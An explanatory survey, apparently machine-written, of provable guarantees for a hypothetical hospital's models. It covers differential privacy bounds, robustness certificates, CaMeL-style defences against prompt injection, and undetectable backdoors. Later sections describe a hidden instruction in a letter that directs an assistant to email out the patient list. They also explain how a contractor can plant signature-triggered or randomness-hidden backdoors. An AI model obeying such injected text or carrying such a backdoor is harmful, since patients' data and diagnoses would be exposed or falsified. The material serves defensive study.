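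Three of the ten, Dwork, Nissim and Smith, had introduced differential privacy in 2006 with Frank McSherry, so they were defending their own definition. They are right about what it promises, and a stricter promise would be hard to combine with useful research, since any discovery about cancer can change what people infer about someone with a known risk factor. Still, the distinction may not be very comforting to the person concerned. If an insurer gets hold of Anna's scan and blood values, it can use the hospital's model to estimate the chance that her tumour has come back. No guarantee about training can prevent this, because the model is meant to make such estimates. The hospital would have to restrict who can use the model, or rely on laws about what insurers may do with the results.

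### Data used before private training begins

Developers often start with a model that someone else has already trained on a huge public dataset (pretraining), and use DP-SGD only for the final training on their own sensitive data. Pretraining makes private models much more accurate. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, pretraining on public photographs raised accuracy on a standard image test at ε = 1 from 56.8 to 94.7 percent. The privacy guarantee covers only the records used in the final training.

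Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models privacy-preserving. They imagine a company that takes GPT-2, an early language model trained on web pages, and fine-tunes it on customers' messages with ε = 0.1. A customer named Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model correctly fills in the number. The company tells him his privacy is intact because the number came from the pretraining data, not the messages. Peter W. is a real person, though, and GPT-2 had memorised his number, which he had included in a report to the government years earlier.

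People's private information can also end up on the web without their knowledge. GPT-2's training data included a long private chat about politics whose participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on such information can cause harm beyond its original publication, because a model can spread scattered information much more widely, just as someone can do harm by collecting a stranger's personal details in one easily accessible place. They call this a moral argument and accept that differential privacy is not technically at fault.

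Another reply is that developers could explain the guarantee better. Tramèr and colleagues think this would be difficult, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy even when it covers all the data. They also worry that leaks from pretraining data could damage trust in projects that protect everyone's records, such as the census. They are probably right that the label misleads people, but a precise statement would remove much of the problem. The hospital could say that its guarantee covers the 20,000 patients' data but not the data used to pretrain the model. If Anna had posted her scan on a public forum, the guarantee would not cover that copy.

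They also question how much the accuracy results mean. All ten categories in the image test mentioned above also appear in the public photographs used for pretraining, so the model had already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before private training began. Medical images may be much less common on the web. One large image model, used without further training, scored 59.6 percent on a medical test where guessing would score about 50 percent.

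Later work by Berrada and colleagues partly addresses this. They pretrained models on public images, fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays and other data, and came close to the accuracy of models trained without privacy. Tramèr and colleagues accept these results as evidence that pretraining can help in medicine. But they note that the experiments covered only a few combinations of datasets and did not include private training from scratch, so they don't show how much of the accuracy came from pretraining. The results are encouraging for the invented hospital, though it would need to test the method on its own scans.

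The most accurate pretrained models are also often too large to run on a phone or a clinic's computer, so users have to send their data to a company's servers. Differential privacy in training doesn't hide what they send. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that interest in smaller models has grown since they first raised this concern.

They suggest pretraining on carefully selected data, asking people for consent, or using differential privacy during pretraining too. Google has released VaultGemma, which Wang and colleagues cite as a large language model trained with differential privacy. The protection for people in such a model's training data again depends on the unit of privacy. A guarantee for each passage of text would protect Peter W. less if his phone number appeared in several passages.

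## What a privacy budget means for an attacker

The training run in the worked case has μ = 1, which the hospital would probably report as ε = 4.4 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Anna cannot tell from either figure how likely an attacker is to find out that she was a patient. Statisticians interpret such figures by treating the attacker as someone testing a hypothesis. The attacker examines the published model and decides whether the hospital trained it with or without Anna's record.

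Two rates describe how well an attack tells members from non-members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Researchers who attack models measure the same two rates, so readers can compare a proof stated in these rates with an experiment.

### Two limits on every attack

Differential privacy limits how much more often an attack can answer "member" when Anna's record is in the data than when it is absent. In terms of the two rates, this limit is

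TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition of differential privacy also covers the models for which the attacker answers "not a member". The attacker gives that answer with probability 1 − FPR if Anna's record is absent and 1 − TPR if it is present. Applying the inequality with the two datasets swapped, and rearranging, gives a minimum for the share of members the attacker misses:

1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

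At ε = 1, with negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1 percent FPR can identify at most 2.7 percent of members. At an FPR of 50 percent, the first inequality sets no real limit, because its upper bound on the TPR is 136 percent, but the second still implies that the attacker misses at least 18 percent of members.

Combining the two inequalities gives the limits for guessing at even odds, 73.1 percent at ε = 1 and 99.97 percent at ε = 8. At these odds, the attacker's chance of being right is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. It is highest when both inequalities hold with equality, where TPR and 1 − FPR both equal e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

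Real attackers seldom start from even odds. Suppose that 50 of the insurer's 5,000 applicants were patients at the clinic. At a 1 percent FPR and ε = 1, the insurer wrongly flags about 50 of the other applicants and correctly flags fewer than two patients on average, so almost every name on its list is wrong.

The same calculation works for beliefs about one person. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the odds that Anna was a member by at most e^ε. A prior belief of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, or about 2.7 percent. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, so the odds can reach 30 to 1, or about 97 percent.

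### The whole curve

For the hospital's run, ε = 4.4 implies that an attacker who starts with even odds could be right up to 98.8 percent of the time. The true limit is 69.1 percent. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the higher one leaves out most of what the proof established.

Dong and colleagues keep all of this information by using a curve instead of a pair of numbers. For each false positive rate α, their trade-off function f gives the smallest share of members an attack could miss. A procedure satisfies f-differential privacy (f-DP) if no attack on any two neighbouring datasets misses a smaller share than f(α) at any α. If the model leaks nothing, f(α) = 1 − α, so an attacker who flags 10 percent of non-members flags only 10 percent of members. A single pair of ε and δ gives a curve made of straight lines, which are the two limits above.

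Gaussian differential privacy uses the curve of the guessing game with two bell curves. Its limit is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a position on the bell curve. In the game, the best strategy is to answer "member" whenever the number drawn is above some threshold. For a 1 percent FPR the threshold has to be 2.33, since a draw from the curve centred on 0 exceeds 2.33 one time in a hundred. If μ = 1, the members' curve has its centre at 1, so a member's draw only has to land 1.33 above the centre. That happens 9.2 percent of the time. An attacker on the hospital's model can therefore catch at most 9.2 percent of members at a 1 percent FPR.

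Gomez and colleagues tabulate these limits for other values of μ, and the last column follows from their figures:

| μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | at 1% FPR | at 10% FPR | Right at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% | 84.1% |

The pair ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow a TPR of about 80 percent at a 1 percent FPR, whereas the run's true Gaussian curve allows only 9.2 percent. The pair's first straight line touches that curve at an FPR of about one in two million and rises far above it everywhere else. The pair ε = 2 and δ = 0.021 is equally true of the same run and gives a limit of 9.5 percent at a 1 percent FPR. Nobody would publish it, because a δ of 0.021 would permit a procedure that exposes one patient in fifty. The Gaussian curve rules out such a procedure because it allows no true positives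 at an FPR of zero.

The gap is just as wide for real models. Gomez and colleagues analysed an image classifier that other researchers had trained with ε = 8. At an FPR of 10 percent, the full curve caps the TPR at 61 percent, while the single pair would allow a TPR of more than 99.9 percent.

The most prominent case is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts. Critics doubted that such a large value protected anyone. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced the number to a sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Converting the combined guarantee directly gives 17.44, but either value would allow an attacker to tell two versions of a person's record apart almost perfectly. The bureau originally stated its guarantee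 as zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise. From that form, Terada and colleagues derive a maximum TPR of 70 percent at a 1 percent FPR. Treating the noise as exactly Gaussian suggests about 49 percent, but nobody has proved that this approximation gives a valid limit. The announced ε therefore led critics to overestimate the risk, though a limit of 70 percent is still a weak guarantee.

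### Attributes, identities and whole records

Anna may care less about membership than about someone learning her mutation or rebuilding her scan. Researchers used to convert ε separately for each of these harms, with inconsistent results. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove a single bound for all three. Their attacker knows every other record and has some prior idea of what Anna's might contain. If b is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the model, then

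chance of success with the model ≤ 1 − f(b)

This is the limit on the TPR, with the baseline b in place of the FPR. If the hospital trains without Anna's record, the model reveals nothing about it that this attacker did not already know, so the attack succeeds with probability at most b. Adding her record changes the probability of any event, including a successful attack, only as far as the curve allows. Because of the curve's shape, the limit also holds on average over all the records Anna might have.

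At μ = 1, an attacker trying to guess the last four digits of a patient's insurance number starts with a 0.01 percent chance of being right and can reach at most 0.33 percent. If the attacker is guessing which of ten equally common treatments she received, the chance can rise from 10 percent to at most 39 percent. Whatever the starting chance, it can rise by no more than 38 percentage points.

For the state-level census data, a standard conversion from ε puts the largest possible rise above 99 points, a more careful earlier method puts it at 73, and Kulynych and colleagues put it at 52. The tighter bound lets developers prove the same level of protection with about 20 percent less noise than the earlier method required. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences while keeping the rise in an attacker's chance of reconstruction below 15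 points. Using the new calculation to set the noise raised the classifier's accuracy from 52 percent, barely better than guessing between positive and negative, to 70 percent. The model trained with less noise leaks more but stays within the same proven limit.

This matters to hospitals because guidelines on health data refer to such risks, not to ε. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two of the researchers, mentions guidelines from the standards body ISO and the European Medicines Agency. But someone has to choose the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues distinguish a marketer, who knows only how common a disease is, from a journalist, who has looked up facts about one patient. They warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by assuming too low a baseline. When the hospital publishes its model for anyone to download, it should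 use the worst case over all baselines, as they recommend for high-risk releases.

An attacker's high success rate does not always indicate a leak. In *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) object to an older measure that reports only how often an attacker reconstructs a record, because it counts correct guesses from general knowledge as leaks. Their alternative measure subtracts the attacker's success on people from the same population who were not in the training data. In *Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, Sauer (2025) tested both measures with actual attacks and found that the older one overstated the risk, especially when attackers used background knowledge.

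Whole records are much harder to recover than single attributes. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove a theorem that explains why in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*. They consider an attacker who knows every record but one. The parameter ρ limits how much information the model can carry about the missing record, and describing a record of d independent numbers takes an amount of information roughly proportional to d. The attacker therefore cannot reconstruct the record accurately when ρ is far below d.

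If the numbers in the record follow independent bell curves, the theorem implies that the attacker's average squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from guessing the mean every time. For example, suppose a record has 100 such numbers and the model has μ = 4, so that ρ = 8. An attacker might catch 95 percent of members at a 1 percent FPR, but the error in reconstructing a record would still be at least 85 percent of the error from guessing the mean. This fits the experiments that Swanberg and colleagues cite, in which reconstruction failed at very large values of ε.

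Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that reconstruction becomes feasible when ρ is far above d, at least for linear regression with noise added to the finished model. Each training record pulls the model's weights in some direction, as does a penalty on large weights, and before the noise is added these pulls cancel out exactly. An attacker who adds up every pull except the missing record's therefore gets a vector that points along that record. The noise distorts this vector, but not enough to hide the record if ρ is large.

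If the data varies in only s independent directions, the transition happens near s. Medical scans of the same organ resemble one another closely, so s is probably smaller than the number of pixels, and the hospital can't use the pixel count as d. The theorem also gives little assurance that a diagnosis will stay private, because a diagnosis is a single yes or no. The hospital needs the bound on attribute inference to assess that risk.

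### Choosing and publishing the number

Advice on ε varies widely. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* that the literature recommends values below 1 but practitioners use larger ones. Kulynych and colleagues describe values below 10 as a common rule of thumb in deep learning. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) calls the choice of parameters arguably the most important challenge for practitioners.

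Pathiraja and Reiter suggest that an organisation first decide how far the release may raise the odds of an attacker learning a sensitive fact about a participant, compared with the odds if that person had stayed out of the data. The organisation can set different limits for attackers with different prior knowledge, and then use the smallest ε that any of those limits requires. Suppose the hospital allows the odds to double at most. Changing a fact in Anna's record amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and ε must be 0.35 or less. Few developers could train a useful neural network with ε that low.

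A developer can also choose the amount of noise without using ε. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), the developer sets a maximum TPR at a chosen FPR, and a program searches for the least noise that guarantees this limit. Suppose the hospital wants a TPR of at most 10 percent at a 1 percent FPR. If it first converts this limit into ε, it needs ε = 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which requires a noise multiplier of about 17.5 for its 100 training steps. If it uses the Gaussian curve directly, a multiplier of 9.6 is enough. The paper reports that this method cuts the noise by up to half and raises accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

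The paper also warns against choosing the amount of noise based only on the attacker's accuracy. A procedure that published each patient's record with probability 10 percent would satisfy even a cap of 55 percent accuracy at even odds. A Gaussian procedure with the same cap would let an attacker identify only 1.9 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate.

Researchers also disagree about which privacy measure to publish. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ, but Terada and colleagues object that it is not on ε's familiar scale and can misrepresent procedures whose noise is not Gaussian. They compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, at equal variance. Laplace looks more private by the usual ε (1 against 4.5), but Gaussian looks more private by μ (0.71 against 1.03). Laplace protects better at a 1 percent FPR, and Gaussian protects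 better at 50 percent. Terada and colleagues propose publishing an "operationally equivalent ε", the value at which pure differential privacy (δ = 0) would give the same limit at a stated FPR. For the census data, it is 4.25 at 1 percent, 2.94 at 5 percent and 3.18 at 10 percent.

Their objection to μ hardly applies to the hospital, since the Gaussian curve describes its run exactly. Gomez and colleagues find that the curve is also very accurate for DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. They recommend other formats where the curve fits badly, and some procedures have no finite μ. Whichever number the hospital chooses, it should publish other information alongside it. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of privacy labels, named nine kinds of information that readers need, including the unit of privacy and the results of empirical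 tests.

In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) thinks the debate over ε unfairly damages differential privacy's reputation. Cyffers argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate in any context and that methods without an ε only hide this difficulty, so complaints about ε may push decision-makers towards unsafe methods. Cyffers also fears that researchers competing for a small ε will game it, and cites some uses of public pretraining as examples.

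One of Cyffers's examples shows how much the meaning of ε depends on context. In a survey method from 1965, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75 percent and falsely otherwise, which gives ε = 1.1. If the question is instead which of 3,790 emoji someone used, the answer at the same ε is wrong 99.92 percent of the time, and a 75 percent chance of a true answer requires an ε of about 9.3. A large ε can therefore be less alarming than it looks, but an attacker who had already narrowed the emoji down to two would be right about 87 percent of the time at ε = 9.3.

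Cyffers is right that no format can determine how much risk the hospital's patients should bear, but the format does cause some of the confusion. A reader who sees only ε = 4.4 would conclude that an attacker could be right about Anna 98.8 percent of the time. The hospital can correct that figure to 69.1 percent without changing its model.

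## Proofs of resistance to manipulated inputs

A robustness certificate proves a limit on how much the hospital model's answer can change when someone alters a particular scan by up to a stated amount. Differential privacy does not provide this guarantee, because it limits how much one patient's record can change the model itself.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The first lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount, such as 2 of 255 brightness levels. The second limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over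 the 150,528 values of a standard colour photograph, the same length comes to less than one level per value.

### Interval bounds and complete verifiers

The simplest certificates come from tracking ranges of numbers through the network. Suppose a toy network reads two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4. One neuron adds them and gets 0.9. Another subtracts the second pixel from the first and gets 0.1. If the difference were negative, this neuron would output 0. The final score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5, so here it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. A positive score means "relapse".

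If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the other neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.3. Combining the worst ends of both ranges gives a lower bound on the score of 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so this method cannot certify the answer. But the worst ends cannot occur together, because the sum reaches 0.7 only if the first pixel is 0.4, and the other neuron reaches 0.3 only if that pixel is 0.6.

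A more careful method considers two cases. If the subtraction gives a positive number, the score simplifies to twice the second pixel minus 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If it gives a negative number, that neuron outputs 0, and the score is the sum minus 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer must stay "relapse".

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes interval bound propagation and complete verification. Interval bound propagation needs the least computation but often fails to prove that safe answers are safe. A complete verifier always reaches the right conclusion if it has enough time. It computes a quick bound, splits the problem on one neuron if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this for each part. The number of cases can double with every neuron that might switch on or off, so 50 such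 neurons could produce about a quadrillion cases. The best tools avoid most of the splitting by using tighter bounds than plain intervals.

If an answer is not safe, a complete verifier eventually finds a changed input that alters it, so the hospital gets either a proof or a working attack unless time runs out. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The participants chose the main track's problems by vote, so these rates may not hold for other networks.

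The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some problems for this network let the attacker change only one pixel. The competition's image-classifying transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models, have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

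For proving robustness, a network's training matters at least as much as its size. De Palma trained one network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 88 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 73 percent after a strong attack that could change each value by 2 levels. A verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2 percent of the first 500. The network may be robust on most of the others, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time. A second network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 82 percent of unaltered images correctly and 71 percent under attack, but the verifier certified 64 percent. The hospital would have to decide before training whether it wants certificates, which would probably mean losing some accuracy.

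### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks too large for verifiers. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it with a proof, and Cohen and colleagues later proved a stronger guarantee. The hospital adds random noise to many copies of a scan, asks the model about each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to the most common answer, not to the model's answer on the original scan.

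The proof resembles the one for Gaussian differential privacy. Suppose an attacker alters the scan by a change of length d. The noisy copies now centre on a point d/σ standard deviations away, so telling copies of the altered scan from copies of the original is the guessing game with two bell curves, with μ = d/σ. The curve for that game limits how much the probability of any answer can change. Let p_A be the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy of the original scan, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. After the change,

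probability of the most common answer ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

probability of the runner-up ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)

The vote stays the same as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Because Φ always increases, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ must be larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ. Solving for d shows that no change shorter than the following radius can alter the vote:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

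Suppose σ = 0.5 and the model answers "relapse" on 99 percent of the noisy copies and "clear" on 1 percent. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the radius is R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. If the split is 80 to 20, the radius falls to 0.42.

The proof holds for a model of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also show that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer change to the input, there is a classifier with exactly these probabilities whose vote changes. The original guarantee of Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy and gave a smaller radius for the same noise.

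Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The number of copies also caps the radius. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise raises the cap, but it also hides details and could obscure a small tumour.

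In one test, certifying a large photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that replacing part of the sampling with calculation made certification nearly ten times faster.

### Certified accuracy today

Another approach is to build a network that cannot amplify changes to its input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If a yes-or-no classifier of this type gives a score 0.8 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.8 can flip the answer. This certificate takes almost no extra computation and, unlike one from smoothing, cannot fail because of sampling. The design works for networks with up to two billion parameters, but the developer must adopt it from the start.

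*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) improves smoothing by using a second model to set the amount of noise for each image. The certificate has to cover this step too, since an attacker might alter the image to change the noise level.

Researchers compare such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of the stated size. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories.

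| Source | Method | Images | Largest change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | complete verifier | CIFAR-10 | 2 levels per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues | complete verifier | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | distance-limiting layers | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | distance-limiting layers | ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
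| Cohen and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet | length 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet | length 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% |

Smoothing has improved a lot since 2019, mostly because developers can combine it with large pretrained models. Sun and colleagues use one model to remove the noise and another to classify the result. Their method gives up some certified accuracy against small changes to gain more against large ones. It certified 48.0 percent of images against changes of length 1 and 17.0 percent against changes of length 2, while the same kind of system with a single noise level of 0.5 certified 52.4 percent at length 1 and none at length 2.

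Even so, the best systems in the table fail to certify about half of the ImageNet images against changes that are hard to see. The hospital might get better results because its task has only two possible answers, but it would have to test this on its own scans.

### What a certificate omits

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the model misses a tumour in the original scan, a certificate for that scan proves that it will also miss the tumour in every slightly altered version.

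The guarantee covers only the stated kind of change. Moving a scan one pixel to the left makes no difference to a doctor, but it alters so many values that the length of the change can be far above any radius in the table. The attacker might also rotate the scan, edit the blood values or send another patient's scan. Researchers could define separate certificates for such changes, but only for the ones they think of in advance. This makes the guarantee narrower than that of differential privacy, which covers every use of the published model.

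The size limit is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small changes partly because people would not notice them, but if no doctor looks at the scan before the model does, an attacker has no reason to keep the change small. A radius of 1.16 may have more to do with how large a change the mathematics can handle than with what an attacker would do.

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for the next patient's scan is robust. For that guarantee, the hospital must certify her scan when it arrives and decide what to do if certification fails. It could send such scans to a radiologist. An attacker might exploit this by making small changes that cause a smoothed classifier to abstain, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is possible even within the certified radius. This would waste the radiologist's time, but it's much less dangerous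 than a wrong answer that looks reliable.

A valid certificate holds against every attack within its stated limits, whereas stronger attacks have broken many unproven defences. However, rounding errors in the software can make a certificate invalid.

### Limiting what a chat assistant can do

The hospital's chat assistant reads text written by strangers. Suppose a doctor asks it to summarise a referral letter and email the summary to Dr Lee. Someone has hidden an instruction in the letter to email the patient list to an outside address. Nobody can prove that a large language model will ignore this instruction, but engineers can restrict which actions the surrounding program lets the letter trigger.

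CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. For example, a doctor might ask an AI assistant to email Dr Lee a summary of a letter that contains a hidden instruction to send out the patient list. The planning model receives the doctor's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, gets a summary from the reading model, looks up Dr Lee's address in the hospital directory and sends the email. The reading model receives the letter and returns a summary, but it cannot use any tools. The hidden instruction may distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the patient list, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the letter.

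This separation is not enough if the doctor asks the assistant to reply to the address given in the letter, because whoever wrote the letter can then choose the recipient without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin and tracks the labels as the program combines values. It checks the labels against a security policy before each use of a tool. The hospital's policy could forbid sending patient data to any address that did not come from the hospital's own directory.

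*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these policies restrict the agent's actions and do not rely on the model to resist malicious instructions. If the software enforces the rules correctly, the hospital does not need to predict how an attacker will word the hidden line. But as with a robustness certificate, the guarantee is only as good as the rules people write. If the policy allows emails to any address in the directory, an attacker with an account there could still receive patient data.

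The separation also prevents some legitimate tasks. If the doctor tells the assistant to follow the letter's instructions, the planning model cannot write the program, because it cannot read the letter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) nevertheless describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. CaMeL was also much more secure there than three common defences, including one that repeats the user's instructions after the untrusted text. According to the paper, the drop should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

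Information is hard to track because a program can reveal it without copying it. Suppose a program sets a note to "no relapse" and changes it to "relapse" only if the letter mentions one. If the letter doesn't, the program copies nothing from it into the note, so a simple tracker gives the note no label, even though the note reveals that the letter mentions no relapse. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify a gap of this kind in CaMeL's tracking and develop a mathematical language for reasoning about such agents. They add that most tracking systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, so the gap would matter little if it revealed no more than that.

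*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL uses for its programs. Even the restricted version lets information travel in too many indirect ways, so the paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Two papers from 2026 extend CaMeL's design. *CaMeLoT* argues that CaMeL's policies apply to only one moment at a time. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that developers can check a plan before it runs. A hospital could use this to require that a doctor approve every letter before it is sent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with systems of several agents, where an instruction planted in one agent's database can reach another agent through their messages.

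### Why nobody can prove that answers are harmless

CaMeL controls the assistant's actions, but the hidden line could still make the reading model write that the patient shows no sign of relapse. Dr Lee would then receive a false summary in an email that complies with every policy.

To prove that manipulated inputs can't make a model give a false or harmful answer, someone would have to define such an answer precisely. In the verification competition, a property consists of limits on the numbers that enter a network and inequalities between the numbers that come out. For a scan, the property could be that the score for "relapse" stays above the score for "clear" whenever no pixel changes by more than 2 levels. In CaMeL, the property could be that no value with a certain label reaches the email tool.

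Nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful answer". Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning, who reads it and what they do with it. A pharmacist needs to know the fatal dose of a painkiller, but the same answer could help a suicidal patient end their life. Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination.

Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the score always stays low. But the proof would only cover the score, so it wouldn't rule out harmful answers that the second network wrongly scores as low. Developers could also try to prove a narrower property, such as that the assistant never prints a patient's insurance number. A simple filter can block the digits themselves, but the assistant might still spell the number out in words or translate it into another language.

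Defining the set of inputs is just as hard. Small changes to a scan can be defined mathematically, but no known measure of distance covers all the ways to rephrase a dangerous request. The competition includes a sentence classifier, but the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters and receives each sentence as 30 numbers. A proof about small changes to those numbers doesn't necessarily cover every sentence with the same meaning.

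Larger verifiers would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to specify what to prove. For now, the hospital can prove limits on its assistant's actions but has to rely on tests to assess its responses.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing has provable limits too. Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to train its model. The contractor could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whichever answer they want by slightly altering any scan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a contractor can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it. As in the definition of a secure cipher, an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial.

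Their first method works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The contractor adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the least significant digits of the pixel values. If it finds one, it reverses the model's answer. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one scan on which the altered model differs from the original, so the hospital could test millions of scans without noticing anything. Even someone who has seen several manipulated scans cannot produce a new one.

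This protects the contractor only against testers who send queries. If the hospital has the model file, it can look for the component that checks signatures.

The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that transforms the data with random numbers before fitting a model. The contractor uses the correct data and runs the correct program, but chooses random numbers with a hidden pattern. Even if the hospital inspects these numbers, telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, which assumes that a different problem is hard.

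Here the hardness assumptions protect the attacker, whereas in earlier sections they protected the hospital's messages and its privacy noise. If someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems, the hospital might be able to detect the backdoor. The result for a tester with full access covers only these two simple kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick, so it might not be possible to hide a backdoor this well in a modern deep network.

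They also see the result as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, but a contractor can make a backdoored copy that no efficient test can distinguish from them. An efficient verifier that certified the robust models would have to reject the copy, since small changes to its inputs alter its answers. But the verifier would then be an efficient test that distinguishes the two, which contradicts the assumption, so no efficient verifier can certify the models that such a method produces.

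The certificates described above still hold despite this theorem. A valid certificate for a scan covers every change up to its stated size, including one that would trigger a backdoor, no matter who trained the model. The theorem implies that models that can hide an undetectable backdoor with such small triggers cannot have certificates like these, which gives developers another reason to use networks designed for verification.

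The hospital may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways:

- The hospital can continue training the model for a few steps in the hope of damaging the backdoor. The paper proves that this can fail, because a contractor can build the signature backdoor to survive such training. Whether the other backdoors can survive it is unknown.
- It can add noise to each scan, much as in randomised smoothing. This works if the hospital knows how large the contractor's changes can be. A contractor who expects this defence can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and the noise required to stop it might make the model useless.
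- It can require a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran the agreed training program correctly. The hospital would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure that the contractor could not choose them, since the second method changes nothing else.

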